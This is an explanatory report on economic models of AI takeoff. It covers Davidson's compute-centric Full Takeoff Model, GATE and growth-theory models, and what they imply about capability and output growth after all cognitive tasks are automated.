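# What economic models of AI takeoff say about capability growth beyond full automation

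## How automation models work and why they stop at 100 percent

Economic models of AI takeoff estimate how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) could go from doing a small part of human work to doing all of it, a transition forecasters call "takeoff." The models build on the economics of automation, which treats work as a long list of tasks that machines gradually take over. To this they add the reasons AI improves: developers spend more on computing, chips get better, and researchers find more efficient algorithms.

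*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents one such model, the Full Takeoff Model, built to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could take over 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could take over 100 percent. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, links the same kind of automation to investment, consumption and economic growth.

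Both models measure AI progress by the share of human tasks that AI can do, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Computing power and software can keep growing after the share reaches that limit. Some forecasters interpret this later growth as progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Whether the models support that interpretation depends a good deal on how they measure AI.

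### Tasks, weights and the automated share

A task-based model starts with a list of things people do for pay. The examples in *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's study, include proofreading a document, writing a poem, checking a mathematical proof and giving medical advice. Each of these splits into subtasks, and the model's list consists of the smallest ones. A task counts as cognitive if a person could do it remotely or if the brain does it. A plumber's cognitive tasks therefore include working out what is wrong with the pipe and deciding what to do next, but not the physical labour.

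Davidson weights each task by the total that people earned doing it in 2020, divided by everything people earned that year. An editor on $60,000 who spends a tenth of her hours proofreading adds $6,000 to the proofreading total. The weights also let us estimate the economic value of automating a percentage of the work. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so AI that could take over 20 percent of the work would be worth something like $10 trillion a year.

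For Davidson, AI can readily perform a task only if organisations would find it profitable to adapt their workflows to the AI and could finish adapting within a year if they made it a priority. A laboratory demonstration is not enough. The automated share is the sum of the weights of all the tasks that meet this standard, and full automation is a share of 100 percent.

The list of tasks does not grow. Davidson acknowledges that new tasks appear all the time in real economies, but his model treats each one as a new application of an old task. *GATE* makes a similar simplification and lists its "static" task space among the model's limitations. This may be tolerable for the years before full automation, but it matters more afterwards, because a list based on the jobs of 2020 leaves out work that no human could do.

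### Effective compute

The remaining ingredient is a rule that turns inputs into an automated share. In these models the main input is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, relative to a base year. The unit of physical computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on a computer. For a training run, the computation that produces an AI system, the formula is:

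effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here is a multiplier on compute. If 2025 algorithms can do with one FLOP what 2020 algorithms did with ten, the software multiplier is 10.

When Davidson was writing, renting an A100, a widely used AI chip, cost about a dollar an hour, and the chip performed about 10^14 FLOP per second. One dollar therefore bought about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, and $10 million bought about 3.6 × 10^24, close to the largest training run of the time. Suppose a developer later spends $1 billion, 100 times as much, on chips that deliver ten times as many FLOP per dollar, and uses algorithms that are ten times as efficient. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 100 × 10 × 10, or 10,000.

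Forecasters usually count such growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so six OOMs are a factor of one million. OOMs are convenient because you can add them instead of multiplying the factors. For example, two OOMs from spending, one from hardware and one from software make four in total.

Growth rates add in the same way. *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows at 30 percent a year, FLOP per dollar at 40 percent and software at 40 percent, all as continuous rates. Effective compute then grows at 110 percent, or about half an OOM a year, so a gap of six OOMs takes about 13 years to cross.

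The weak point of the measure is the software multiplier, which nobody observes directly. Saying that today's algorithms are ten times as efficient means that someone using the old algorithms would have needed ten times the computation to get an equally good system. *GATE* acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, and that an improvement can be worth more at one scale of computation than at another. If a new method produced something that the old algorithms could not reach at any scale, this conversion would give an infinite multiplier, which is unusable. Researchers can test the conversion over short stretches by training systems with both old and new algorithms, but they cannot check an estimate of six OOMs of software progress beyond anything in existence this way.

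### Training compute and runtime compute

Effective compute is used both to train AI systems and to run them. Training compute determines what a system can do, while runtime compute determines how many copies of it can work at once and how fast.

Davidson separates the tasks AI can perform from the tasks it can automate, because automating a task also requires enough compute to do it at scale. If a system could perform half of all cognitive tasks but there were only enough chips to run one copy, it would automate almost none of them. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only when there is enough runtime compute to write more than a billion equally useful ones.

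In practice, Davidson expects runtime compute to be the lesser obstacle, because the chips that train a system can afterwards run it. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which a four-month training run uses 10^32 effective FLOP. If the developer then uses a tenth of that computing capacity to run copies of the system, and each copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second to do one person's work, it can run about 100 million copies.

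The two kinds of compute can also substitute for each other, up to a point. A model often does better when it uses more compute to answer a question, for instance by producing many answers and keeping the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking one helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. He guesses that such substitution could shrink the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more.

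*GATE* makes the same split between an "extensive margin" and an "intensive margin" of automation. Automation on the extensive margin means that AI can do a larger share of the tasks, up to a maximum of 100 percent. Automation on the intensive margin means that more digital workers are available for the tasks AI can already do, and it has no maximum.

### The ceiling

Davidson's best guess puts 20 percent of cognitive tasks within reach of a training run of 10^32 effective FLOP, and 100 percent within reach of one of 10^36. He calls the distance between them the effective FLOP gap. Here it is four OOMs, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. Joining the two points with a straight line, purely for illustration, gives a share that rises by 20 percentage points per OOM:

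automated share = 20% + 20% × (OOMs above 10^32), up to a maximum of 100%

With enough runtime compute to put every capable system to work, the curve runs as follows.

| Effective training compute (FLOP) | Automated share | OOMs past full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 20% | – |
| 10^34 | 60% | – |
| 10^36 | 100% | 0 |
| 10^37 | 100% | 1 |
| 10^42 | 100% | 6 |

Raising training compute from 10^34 to 10^36 FLOP adds 40 percentage points to the share of tasks automated, but raising it another millionfold, to 10^42, adds nothing. Though the compute level at which the curve flattens is a guess, and perhaps a bad one, the curve must flatten somewhere because it plots the share of a fixed list of tasks, which can't exceed 100 percent.

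Davidson illustrates the idea with the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising tide. Arithmetic and chess lie on low ground and flood early, while art and science are on high ground. At full automation the whole landscape is under water. The water can keep getting deeper after that, but the automated share, which corresponds to the flooded area, stays at 100 percent. Superintelligence, if the picture extends that far, would correspond to greater depth.

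The simulation keeps running after full automation. It still tracks economic output, the stock of chips, the number of AI systems and what Davidson calls cognitive output, which he measures by the number of remote human workers it would take to add the same value. These quantities can grow without limit, but they describe how much human-equivalent work gets done and give little information about what a single system can do that a person cannot. As Davidson acknowledges, his framework can estimate when AI's cognitive output will exceed that of 10 billion humans, but not when AI will be superhuman at persuasion.

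### Where the clock starts

The point on the curve where AI can perform everything on the list corresponds to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and it can be a collection of narrower systems working together. He defines superintelligence as AI that "very significantly surpasses humans" at about 100 percent of those tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a higher point of comparison in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he described an intellect much smarter than the best humans.

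A competent professional is far less capable than the best person in most fields. If AI reaches 100 percent on the curve by matching professionals, some of the orders of magnitude that follow are needed to catch up with the best humans, and only the rest take it beyond them.

Projections also differ in which kind of full automation they start from. Davidson's main milestone is the automation of all cognitive work. Others start from the automation of AI research alone, which could arrive earlier. Under the Full Takeoff Model's assumptions, AI may already have automated 40 percent of research and development tasks by the time it can automate 20 percent of tasks in the general economy. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the research milestone and defines AI research at a company as fully automated when removing all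 but five or ten of the humans would slow progress by less than 5 percent.

Suppose AI research is fully automated at 10^35 effective FLOP and all cognitive work at 10^36. A forecast of six OOMs "after full automation" then ends at 10^41 if it counts from the automation of AI research, and at 10^42 if it counts from the automation of all cognitive work. If it counts from AI research, the first of the six OOMs only automates the remaining cognitive work and doesn't take AI beyond what humans already do.

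The Redwood Research essay covers only OOMs from software progress, while effective compute in Davidson's formula also rises with better chips and larger budgets. Two forecasts of "six OOMs" may therefore start from different points and include different sources of growth.

### What further compute might buy

Even if we knew the number of OOMs, we still wouldn't know what they would mean for capability. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* usefully divides the possibilities into three forms, which are summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book's third chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on problems that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other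 animals cannot, and it need not be any faster than a person.

Extra runtime compute leads most directly to collective superintelligence, because developers can run more copies, and it can also contribute to speed superintelligence. Extra training compute is the more natural route to quality superintelligence. Better algorithms could contribute to any of the three, and a developer would have to choose how to divide the gain among them.

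The forms are not interchangeable on a given job. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side are only a little quicker than one. Speed and headcount can be measured in numbers, but *Superintelligence 5* notes that there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of an intelligence by ten.

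Bostrom thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since a large enough collective could work out how to build something smarter than its members. The order in which they arrive therefore matters less in the long run, but the distinction still matters for interpreting a forecast. Speed and numbers could produce superintelligence in Bostrom's sense from systems no more skilled than a good professional, so AI could outperform humanity without any rise in individual skill past the point where the curve goes flat. A forecaster who expects the same OOMs to produce new kinds of thought is making a different claim, which needs different evidence.

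So for any model that runs past full automation, we need to ask how many orders of magnitude of effective compute follow, and from which milestone they are counted. We also need to ask whether that increase means more workers, faster workers, or minds that can do what no human can.

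## Davidson's 2023 takeoff model after AGI

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model mainly to time the period before full automation, when AI falls short of people but already has a huge impact. He thought more depended on this period than on the one from human-level AI to superintelligence, which Bostrom had called "takeoff." He still offered a best guess that superintelligence follows AGI in less than a year. That guess is based partly on his simulation and partly on his own judgment about what the simulation's numbers would mean.

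### A forecast made in 2023

At each small time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and how many tasks AI can perform at that level. Automating those tasks raises economic output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which makes the next training run larger. Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges he found plausible. The median time for AI to go from performing 20 percent of cognitive tasks to performing all of them was about three years, and the median date for full automation was 2043.

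Several of the model's inputs are now out of date. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI once it could automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and that spending would then grow much faster. He guessed this would happen around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* already found far too conservative. He took the largest training run to be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and AI investment to be in the tens of billions of dollars. He also discarded any sampled inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy. For software he assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, although most measurements he had seen pointed to one or two years, and forecasters have since made newer estimates. In the fastest 1 percent of his runs, full automation arrives before the end of 2025.

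Most of these inputs affect when full automation happens, and an account of what comes next can still be right if that date is wrong. But what comes next does depend on how much computing power exists at that point. If AGI arrives early, after a much smaller training run than Davidson expected, there are fewer copies of it to work on further research.

### The effective FLOP gap

The model has two fixed points, 10^32 effective FLOP for 20 percent of tasks and 10^36 for 100 percent. The upper one is based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate the computation needed for transformative AI. Her median was 10^35, and in *Takeoff speeds report* Davidson adds one order of magnitude because he thinks AGI is harder to achieve than transformative AI.

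Davidson's estimate of four OOMs between the two points is a compromise between conflicting pieces of evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size would cross the gap, which implies about five OOMs. Extrapolated benchmark scores suggest that language models will master some tests about four OOMs before others, and the gap could be wider for paid work, which is more varied. Human brain sizes suggest a much narrower gap of about two OOMs. People with brains 10 percent bigger have roughly five more IQ points on average, so by what he calls a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times bigger would add about 120.

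An outside reviewer, whose comments appear in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought some of this evidence was the wrong kind. The reviewer argued that the gap depends on how much harder the hardest paid task is for a machine than the easiest one. Evidence about brain size shows how much one general ability improves with more computation, so it gives at most a lower bound on the gap. The reviewer also believed Davidson was averaging several lower bounds when he should have used the highest. On this reading, the gap is probably wider than four orders of magnitude.

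A wider gap would also change the state of the world when AGI arrives. If the requirements for AGI stay the same, a wider gap means that useful but limited AI appears earlier and has longer to speed up research on chips and algorithms. The model estimates that automating the last 80 percentage points of the task list takes four OOMs, but it doesn't estimate what a fifth would add beyond AGI.

### Why output comes to depend on the number of AIs

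Before full automation, the tasks that only people can do hold output back. Davidson illustrates this with a toy economy in which AI has automated a fraction x of the tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Adding more AIs raises it further, up to a limit:

maximum increase in output = 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The formula comes from a CES function, which combines tasks into output and uses one parameter, ρ, for how well one task can substitute for another. Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5 makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64, depending on how many AIs are running.

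At x = 100 percent the formula divides by zero. Human labour no longer limits output in the toy economy, and output becomes proportional to the number of AIs, which grows with the effective compute for running them. A tenfold improvement in software therefore allows ten times as many AGIs to run on the same chips, but each is no better at its work than before.

Davidson's best guesses imply that by the time a developer has trained AGI, there will be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies. The earlier example of a four-month training run gives the same figure if the run uses 10^36 effective FLOP and all of its computing capacity then goes to running copies. A footnote in *Takeoff speeds report* gives a much lower estimate, in which the world can't quite run 1 billion AGIs at first but can typically run 10 billion within two years. The two estimates of the starting population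 differ by at least four OOMs, which suggests that the model constrains it only loosely. Both are far larger than the tens of thousands of people who were working on the software of leading AI systems.

For the under-a-year estimate, Davidson counts a system as AGI only if it can perform every task without using extra runtime compute to make up for too little training, so full automation could come before AGI. Suppose a developer trains a system with 10^34 effective FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI in this sense requires, and then gives it enough runtime compute for 100 billion AGIs. Davidson suggests that this might yield the output of 1 billion AGIs, more than enough to automate all cognitive work. In that case, training compute would still have to grow by two OOMs after full automation before the under-a-year period begins.

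### The capital bottleneck

The full model drops the toy economy's assumption that output keeps pace with the number of AIs. Machines and equipment do a fixed fraction of its tasks, and neither people nor AIs can replace them. If AI automated all cognitive work and we could run unlimited AGIs but had no extra capital, Davidson's "wild guess" is that GDP would rise about sixfold and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. The footnote on GDP in *Takeoff speeds report* gives a limit of about fourfold. He doesn't reconcile the two GDP figures, but both are much smaller than the growth in AI labour that produces them.

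A simple CES function shows how quickly such a ceiling takes hold. Let N be the factor by which cognitive labour has grown and a the weight of capital, keep ρ at −0.5, and hold capital fixed:

increase in output = [a + (1 − a) × N^(−0.5)]^(−2)

As N grows without limit, this approaches a ceiling of 1/a². The ceiling is 100 when the weight a is 0.1, about 6 when it is 0.4, and 4 when it is 0.5. These illustrative weights reproduce Davidson's ceilings but are not inputs from his model.

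| Growth in cognitive labour | Increase in GDP (a = 0.4) | Increase in hardware research (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.9× | 6.8× |
| 100× | 4.7× | 28× |
| 1,000× | 5.7× | 61× |
| 10,000× | 6.1× | 84× |
| 1,000,000× | 6.2× | 98× |

In this example, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase in cognitive labour adds about 9 percent to GDP. *Takeoff speeds report* similarly says that going from 100 billion to 1 trillion AGIs might increase GDP by much less than a factor of two. So GDP could look almost flat while AI grew explosively, at least until people and machines had built more factories, laboratories and power stations. The simulation does let capital and technology grow, so the ceiling rises over the years.

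Software research needs little physical equipment apart from computers, so in the model the computing power used for experiments takes the place of capital. Davidson acknowledges that a shortage of this computing power could slow software progress. For the year after AGI, this limit matters more than the one on GDP because his forecast depends mainly on software progress.

### The argument for superintelligence within a year

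Davidson notes that human effort alone was already doubling the efficiency of AI software roughly once a year. By the time AGI exists, developers will be able to run enough copies of it to increase the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold. Progress ten times as fast would shorten the doubling time from 12 months to 1.2. AGIs would also be superhuman in some areas, would need no sleep or leisure, and might think much faster than people, so he expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less.

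He also thinks it more likely than not that the doublings would then speed up. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. He calls this a "software-only singularity" and expects it to continue until the total cognitive output of AI has risen by several orders of magnitude. By his shaky estimate from historical data, each doubling of cumulative research spending has produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. That return would be high enough to keep the loop accelerating if it lasted.

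Hardware would add to this, because the world's stock of computing power may be growing very fast when AGI arrives. Davidson expects AI to be doing a good part of chip design years before AGI, and it may also be getting more out of existing chip factories and helping to build new ones.

But ten times the labour produces less than ten times the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The model includes a penalty for this, which is often represented by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. At a power of 0.7, ten times the researchers make only five times the progress, and the doubling takes 2.4 months. Shortening it to one month takes about 35 times the researchers, which is easy with billions of AGIs. At a power of 0.1, it would take about 60 billion times the researchers. In the discussion of *Review Report of Davidson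 on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, one reader varied the power between 0.7 and 0.1 and found large changes in the results, especially with conservative values for the other inputs. Davidson ranks this penalty as the third most important input for takeoff speed.

He also gives reasons why the year might turn out longer:

- Software or hardware progress may have become much harder by the time AGI arrives.
- Researchers may have to wait for expensive computational experiments, or for training runs that last months.
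- Better chips may depend on physical experiments, which AGIs cannot hurry much.
- AI may be slow to reach the chip industry, so that AGI comes before weaker systems have done much for hardware.
- If training AGI takes less than about 10^28 effective FLOP, there may be too few copies to speed up research significantly.

The last of these follows from the earlier arithmetic. A four-month run of 10^28 FLOP uses 10^21 FLOP per second, enough for 100,000 copies if each still needs 10^16 FLOP per second. That would be a useful but not overwhelming addition to a field of tens of thousands of people. Davidson considers these barriers and still expects that developers could reach superintelligence within a year.

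### Counting the orders of magnitude

Davidson's forecast gives a date for superintelligence but no number of OOMs. We can roughly estimate the number from his simulation's median doubling times for software and FLOP per dollar, which he reports at several points before full automation. A doubling is 0.301 OOMs, so dividing 0.301 by the doubling time in years gives OOMs per year.

| Years before full automation | Software doubling time (years) | FLOP per dollar doubling time (years) | Software, OOMs per year | FLOP per dollar, OOMs per year |
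|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If the rates in the bottom row held for a year, software would improve by 1.5 OOMs and hardware by 1.0. Together, these gains would multiply effective compute by about 300, not counting any increase in spending.

That total combines medians that Davidson took separately, and the run with the median software speed is generally not the run with the median hardware speed. The total may therefore not match any of his 10,000 simulations. The rates also come from the year before full automation, when they were changing fast. The median software doubling time falls from 1.2 years to 0.2 in a single year. Holding the rates constant underestimates later growth if the acceleration continues and overestimates it if a shortage of experiments or chips stops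 the acceleration.

Extrapolating from his claim about the first doubling gives a higher number. The claim doesn't cover later doublings, but if software doubled every month for a year, it would improve by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096, which is 3.6 OOMs.

Davidson points out that the line for software in the online version of the model goes "almost vertical" near AGI. In a forum debate under snewman's sceptical post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a commenter who worked at OpenAI recommended trying different settings and watching the slope of the line after AGI. The commenter found it hard to avoid a gain of several orders of magnitude within one year, after which the curve levels off.

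These figures agree reasonably well, but their agreement is only weak evidence for them, because the table and the graph come from the same simulation and the monthly doubling comes from Davidson, who chose its inputs. On roughly his settings, the model produces somewhere between one and four orders of magnitude of software progress in the year around AGI.

### Where superintelligence comes in

The same commenter noted that the model contains no definition of superintelligence and used several orders of magnitude of software progress as a stand-in. Davidson's forecast needs a similar stand-in, because his definition of superintelligence requires AI to surpass people by a wide margin and the simulation doesn't measure that margin. Even a run that continues for a decade past AGI can't show when superintelligence arrives.

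*Takeoff speeds report* says in a footnote that individual AIs would not necessarily exceed human abilities by the time the world can run 10 billion AGIs, because the framework fits best with AGI as a collection of narrower systems, none of them as general as a person. Davidson personally expects that very soon after AIs can collectively do everything people do, developers will be able to build a single system that exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He may well be right, but no equation in the model supports this expectation.

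The brain-size evidence is the closest the model comes to evidence about capability beyond the human range. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that a model ten times larger, which would take about a hundred times the training compute, would gain about 110 IQ points. Davidson uses this to estimate the distance from an IQ of 45 to one of 155, which is already a stretch because the relationship comes from small differences in brain volume among ordinary people. Extending it past the human range would predict extraordinary capability within a few OOMs, but the evidence can't show whether the next hundredfold increase in compute would add as much, or what another 110 points would mean.

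Because the model has no measure of skill, it could also underestimate the speed of progress. The commenter suspected that it treated everything above AGI as 100 percent automation, although a superintelligence doing all the research would presumably get much further than an AGI doing all the research. The poster replied that the model might well underestimate progress if each doubling of efficiency meant only twice as many AGIs per dollar, since one much smarter AI could be worth a very large number of lesser ones. Neither was sure how the model handled this. Davidson describes output after full automation as depending on the number of AIs, which suggests that the commenter's suspicion was correct.

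In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the outside reviewer expected that, even before full automation, AI would contribute new types of cognitive labour that people could not do at all, and asked how hard it would be to add such tasks to the CES functions. After full automation, these tasks would be the main way for greater skill to affect the model's output.

### Doubts about the pace

The reviewer's other main objection is that the model leaves out the delay between inventing an improvement and putting it to use. However clever the researchers are, growth can keep accelerating towards a singularity only if that delay shrinks towards zero. Suppose each new generation of AI takes two months to train and install. That allows six generations in a year, and each would have to be four times as efficient as the one before to gain 3.6 OOMs. This is possible, but it's a much stronger claim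 than it appears from a smooth curve. The reviewer found it plausible that delays would shrink enough, but wanted Davidson either to argue for this or to include the delays in the model.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* doubts that the acceleration would occur. It grants that fully automated AI research might be like having 100 times as many people on the job. But the virtual researchers would still compete for limited computing power to test their ideas, they would have outgrown the human writing that current models learn from, and the easy discoveries would already have been made. It considers it possible that progress would double for several years, or that the extra labour would only maintain the existing pace. Even modestly superhuman AI might not speed up progress much, though it considers a rapid acceleration conceivable at that stage.

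Much of the disagreement between snewman and Davidson comes from the starting AI population. snewman roughly calculates that the leading developer would have about 140,000 copies, which he treats as worth perhaps a million people because they work around the clock and waste less time. Davidson's best guess for the whole world is 10 trillion. Their disagreement about training data is harder to assess because Davidson's model has no variable for data. snewman concedes that AI models already produce training data for other models, so the shortage may not last. Overall, he considered his views mostly compatible with Davidson's but more conservative.

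The discussion of *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* includes two obstacles to physical growth. The chip industry depends on Taiwan, and one commenter expects that scaling up new technologies such as advanced robots would cause shortages of things that were never scarce before. Such shortages would slow the hardware half of the OOM count more than the software half.

Davidson's model may underestimate growth because it multiplies hardware by software, which assumes that doubling an algorithm's efficiency doubles effective compute at any scale. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites experiments in which the advantage of transformers, the design behind current language models, over an older design called the LSTM grew with scale. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed computation that rose as the 1.18th power of the transformer's. Between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP, this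 would make the switch from LSTMs to transformers worth about 150 times more than a fixed multiplier suggests. If the pattern continued for six more OOMs, the advantage would grow by another factor of 12. One comparison between two designs is weak evidence for a trend over 18 OOMs, but the same growth in physical compute could still produce noticeably more effective compute than the model calculates.

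The reviewer also suggested validating the model by starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade, or by picking out surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. Davidson had probably fitted some of the inputs to those same years, so a good result from the 2012 test would be weak evidence. Both tests would also cover only the approach to full automation, and there is no historical record to compare with the model's predictions for the year after AGI.

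## Economic growth once every task is automated

Growth theorists have no fully automated economy to observe either, so they use equations. They specify how tasks combine into output, let machines take over more of the tasks, and derive what happens when machines do them all. Their models leave out most of what Davidson simulated about training runs and chips, which makes it easier to see which assumption produces which result and where, if anywhere, superhuman ability could enter.

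### Weak links

Most of these models start from the CES function, the formula behind the ceilings in Davidson's toy economy. The letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution." For a list of equally important tasks, the function is:

output = A × [average of x^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ)

Here x is the amount of a task that gets done, A is general productivity, and ρ determines how easily one task can substitute for another. The tasks are perfect substitutes when ρ = 1 and complements when ρ is below zero. The lower ρ is, the more output depends on whichever task gets done least. Many economists instead quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so Davidson's ρ = −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds. Aghion, Jones and Jones use a negative ρ in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and call the result a "weak link" production function.

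If ρ = −0.5, A = 1 and an economy completes one unit of every task, output is 1. If AI then becomes unboundedly productive at half the tasks and the other half stays the same, x^ρ goes to zero for the improved tasks, and output approaches (½)^(−2), or 4. If productivity instead rises tenfold at every task, output rises to (10^(−0.5))^(−2), or 10.

| Rise in productivity | Output, compared with the start |
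|---|---|
| 10× at half the tasks | 2.3× |
| 100× at half the tasks | 3.3× |
| 1,000,000× at half the tasks | 3.99× |
| Unlimited at half the tasks | 4× |
| 10× at every task | 10× |

The factor of four assumes that people stay in the jobs they had. If everyone from the automated half moved to the other half, twice as much of that work would get done and output would rise eightfold. This is the upper figure from Davidson's formula for automating half the tasks.

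Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to parts of the American economy. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP and nothing else changes, then:

increase in output = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Setting s to one half and σ to two thirds gives the factor of four again. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent if σ is one half. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP and calculate that making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 18 percent with σ = 0.3, their baseline value. With Davidson's value of two thirds, GDP would rise by a factor of 2.25. The difference between these two forecasts comes entirely from σ, which is hard to measure.

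The last few tasks to be automated can limit output. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks, but people must always do the remaining 5 percent. Under the formula, output is then multiplied by about 3.6 if σ is 0.3 and by 400 if σ is two thirds. In both cases, improving the machines further would add nothing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a task that limits output in this way: computers invert matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

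### After the last task

When machines can do every task, the supply of people no longer limits output. In the simplest version, which economists call an AK economy, output equals A × K, where K is the stock of machines and other capital. Each machine adds as much output as the one before it, and part of that output can pay for more machines. Aghion and colleagues derive the growth rate:

growth rate of output = g + s × A − δ

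In this formula, g is the growth rate of A, s is the fraction of output that goes into new capital, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. In a hypothetical example where s is 0.4, A is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and g is 2 percent, output grows at 12 percent a year. After about 35 years, A has doubled and output grows at 32 percent a year. Growth keeps accelerating even though technology improves at a constant rate.

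Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, arrive at an AK economy by a route closer to the compute-based models. They rank tasks by complexity, preferably measured as the computation a machine needs to do the task. An automation index, which rises exponentially like Moore's law, marks the most complex task that machines can do. At low levels of automation, workers are scarce and output follows a CES function of capital and labour. At high levels, the equation becomes:

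output = A × (K + L)

K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. Once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), which is before full automation, a unit of capital adds as much output as a unit of labour. This happens at 50 percent if there are equal amounts of capital and labour, and at about 91 percent if there is ten times as much capital. Automating more tasks after that leaves output unchanged, because there isn't enough capital to take advantage of it. Going from no automation to full automation only doubles output in the first example and multiplies it by eleven in the second.

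Further growth has to come from building more capital. Korinek and Suh keep A constant in their main model, so after full automation output settles into steady growth:

growth rate of output = (A − discount rate − depreciation rate) / η

The discount rate measures impatience, and η measures how strongly households prefer smooth consumption to rising consumption. The simulation sets A to 0.5, the discount rate to 0.04, depreciation to 0.1 and η to 2. These four settings, none of which describes how capable the AI is, give growth of 18 percent a year. The economy ends up growing at this rate whether full automation takes five years or twenty.

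All of this assumes that the complexity of human tasks has a maximum, which machines pass at some definite date. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain for people. In one version of this case, which Korinek and Suh call "business as usual," machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and output grows at about 2 percent a year indefinitely. Their reason for assuming a maximum is that the human brain can only do a finite amount of computation. That is a good reason to expect a limit on what machines would have to match, but it doesn't guarantee full automation, because a society might decide to keep human judges and priests however good the machines become.

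### When AI also does the research

The growth rates above treat technical progress as something that arrives from outside. If machines also do all the research, Aghion and colleagues replace that assumption with an equation for new ideas:

increase in A per unit of time = K × A^φ

The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. A simpler equation without capital shows what happens when φ is positive. In it, the stock of knowledge, A, increases at the rate A^(1 + φ) and becomes infinite at time 1/(φ × A₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting level. If A starts at 1, that takes two units of time with φ = 0.5 and ten with φ = 0.1. No economy can produce infinite output, so growth would presumably speed up until it met a limit that the equation leaves out.

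If φ is negative, ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and growth in the simpler equation slows. Aghion and colleagues think the evidence on innovation is consistent with low values of φ. AI could perhaps absorb more existing knowledge than any person can, but it would still be searching for the same undiscovered ideas.

Korinek and Suh extend their model to research and find that harder ideas don't necessarily prevent an explosion. If machines do enough of the work of making goods, capital piles up fast enough to outweigh any finite difficulty in research. A firmer obstacle is an input that nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals or energy. They add one, M, to the production function:

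output = A × (K + L)^α × M^(1 − α)

If productivity (A) stays constant, each new unit of capital has less of the scarce resources (M) to work with, so output eventually levels off even though machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh expect AI to speed up research and scarce resources to slow growth later, but they don't combine the two effects in one model, so we can't use their model to estimate how large the economy would get before scarcity slows growth.

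Aghion and colleagues make a related point about physics. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics leave power stations much less room to improve. If both are essential, power stations eventually limit the rate of growth. Economic growth has not accelerated over the same period, so we can't assume that output will grow in proportion to computation.

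Jones and Tonetti try to estimate when the explosion would happen by fitting a model of this kind to American data since 1950. They estimate that if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth since then, because better machines would have improved too few tasks. If AI continues this historical pattern, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, the model has incomes becoming infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

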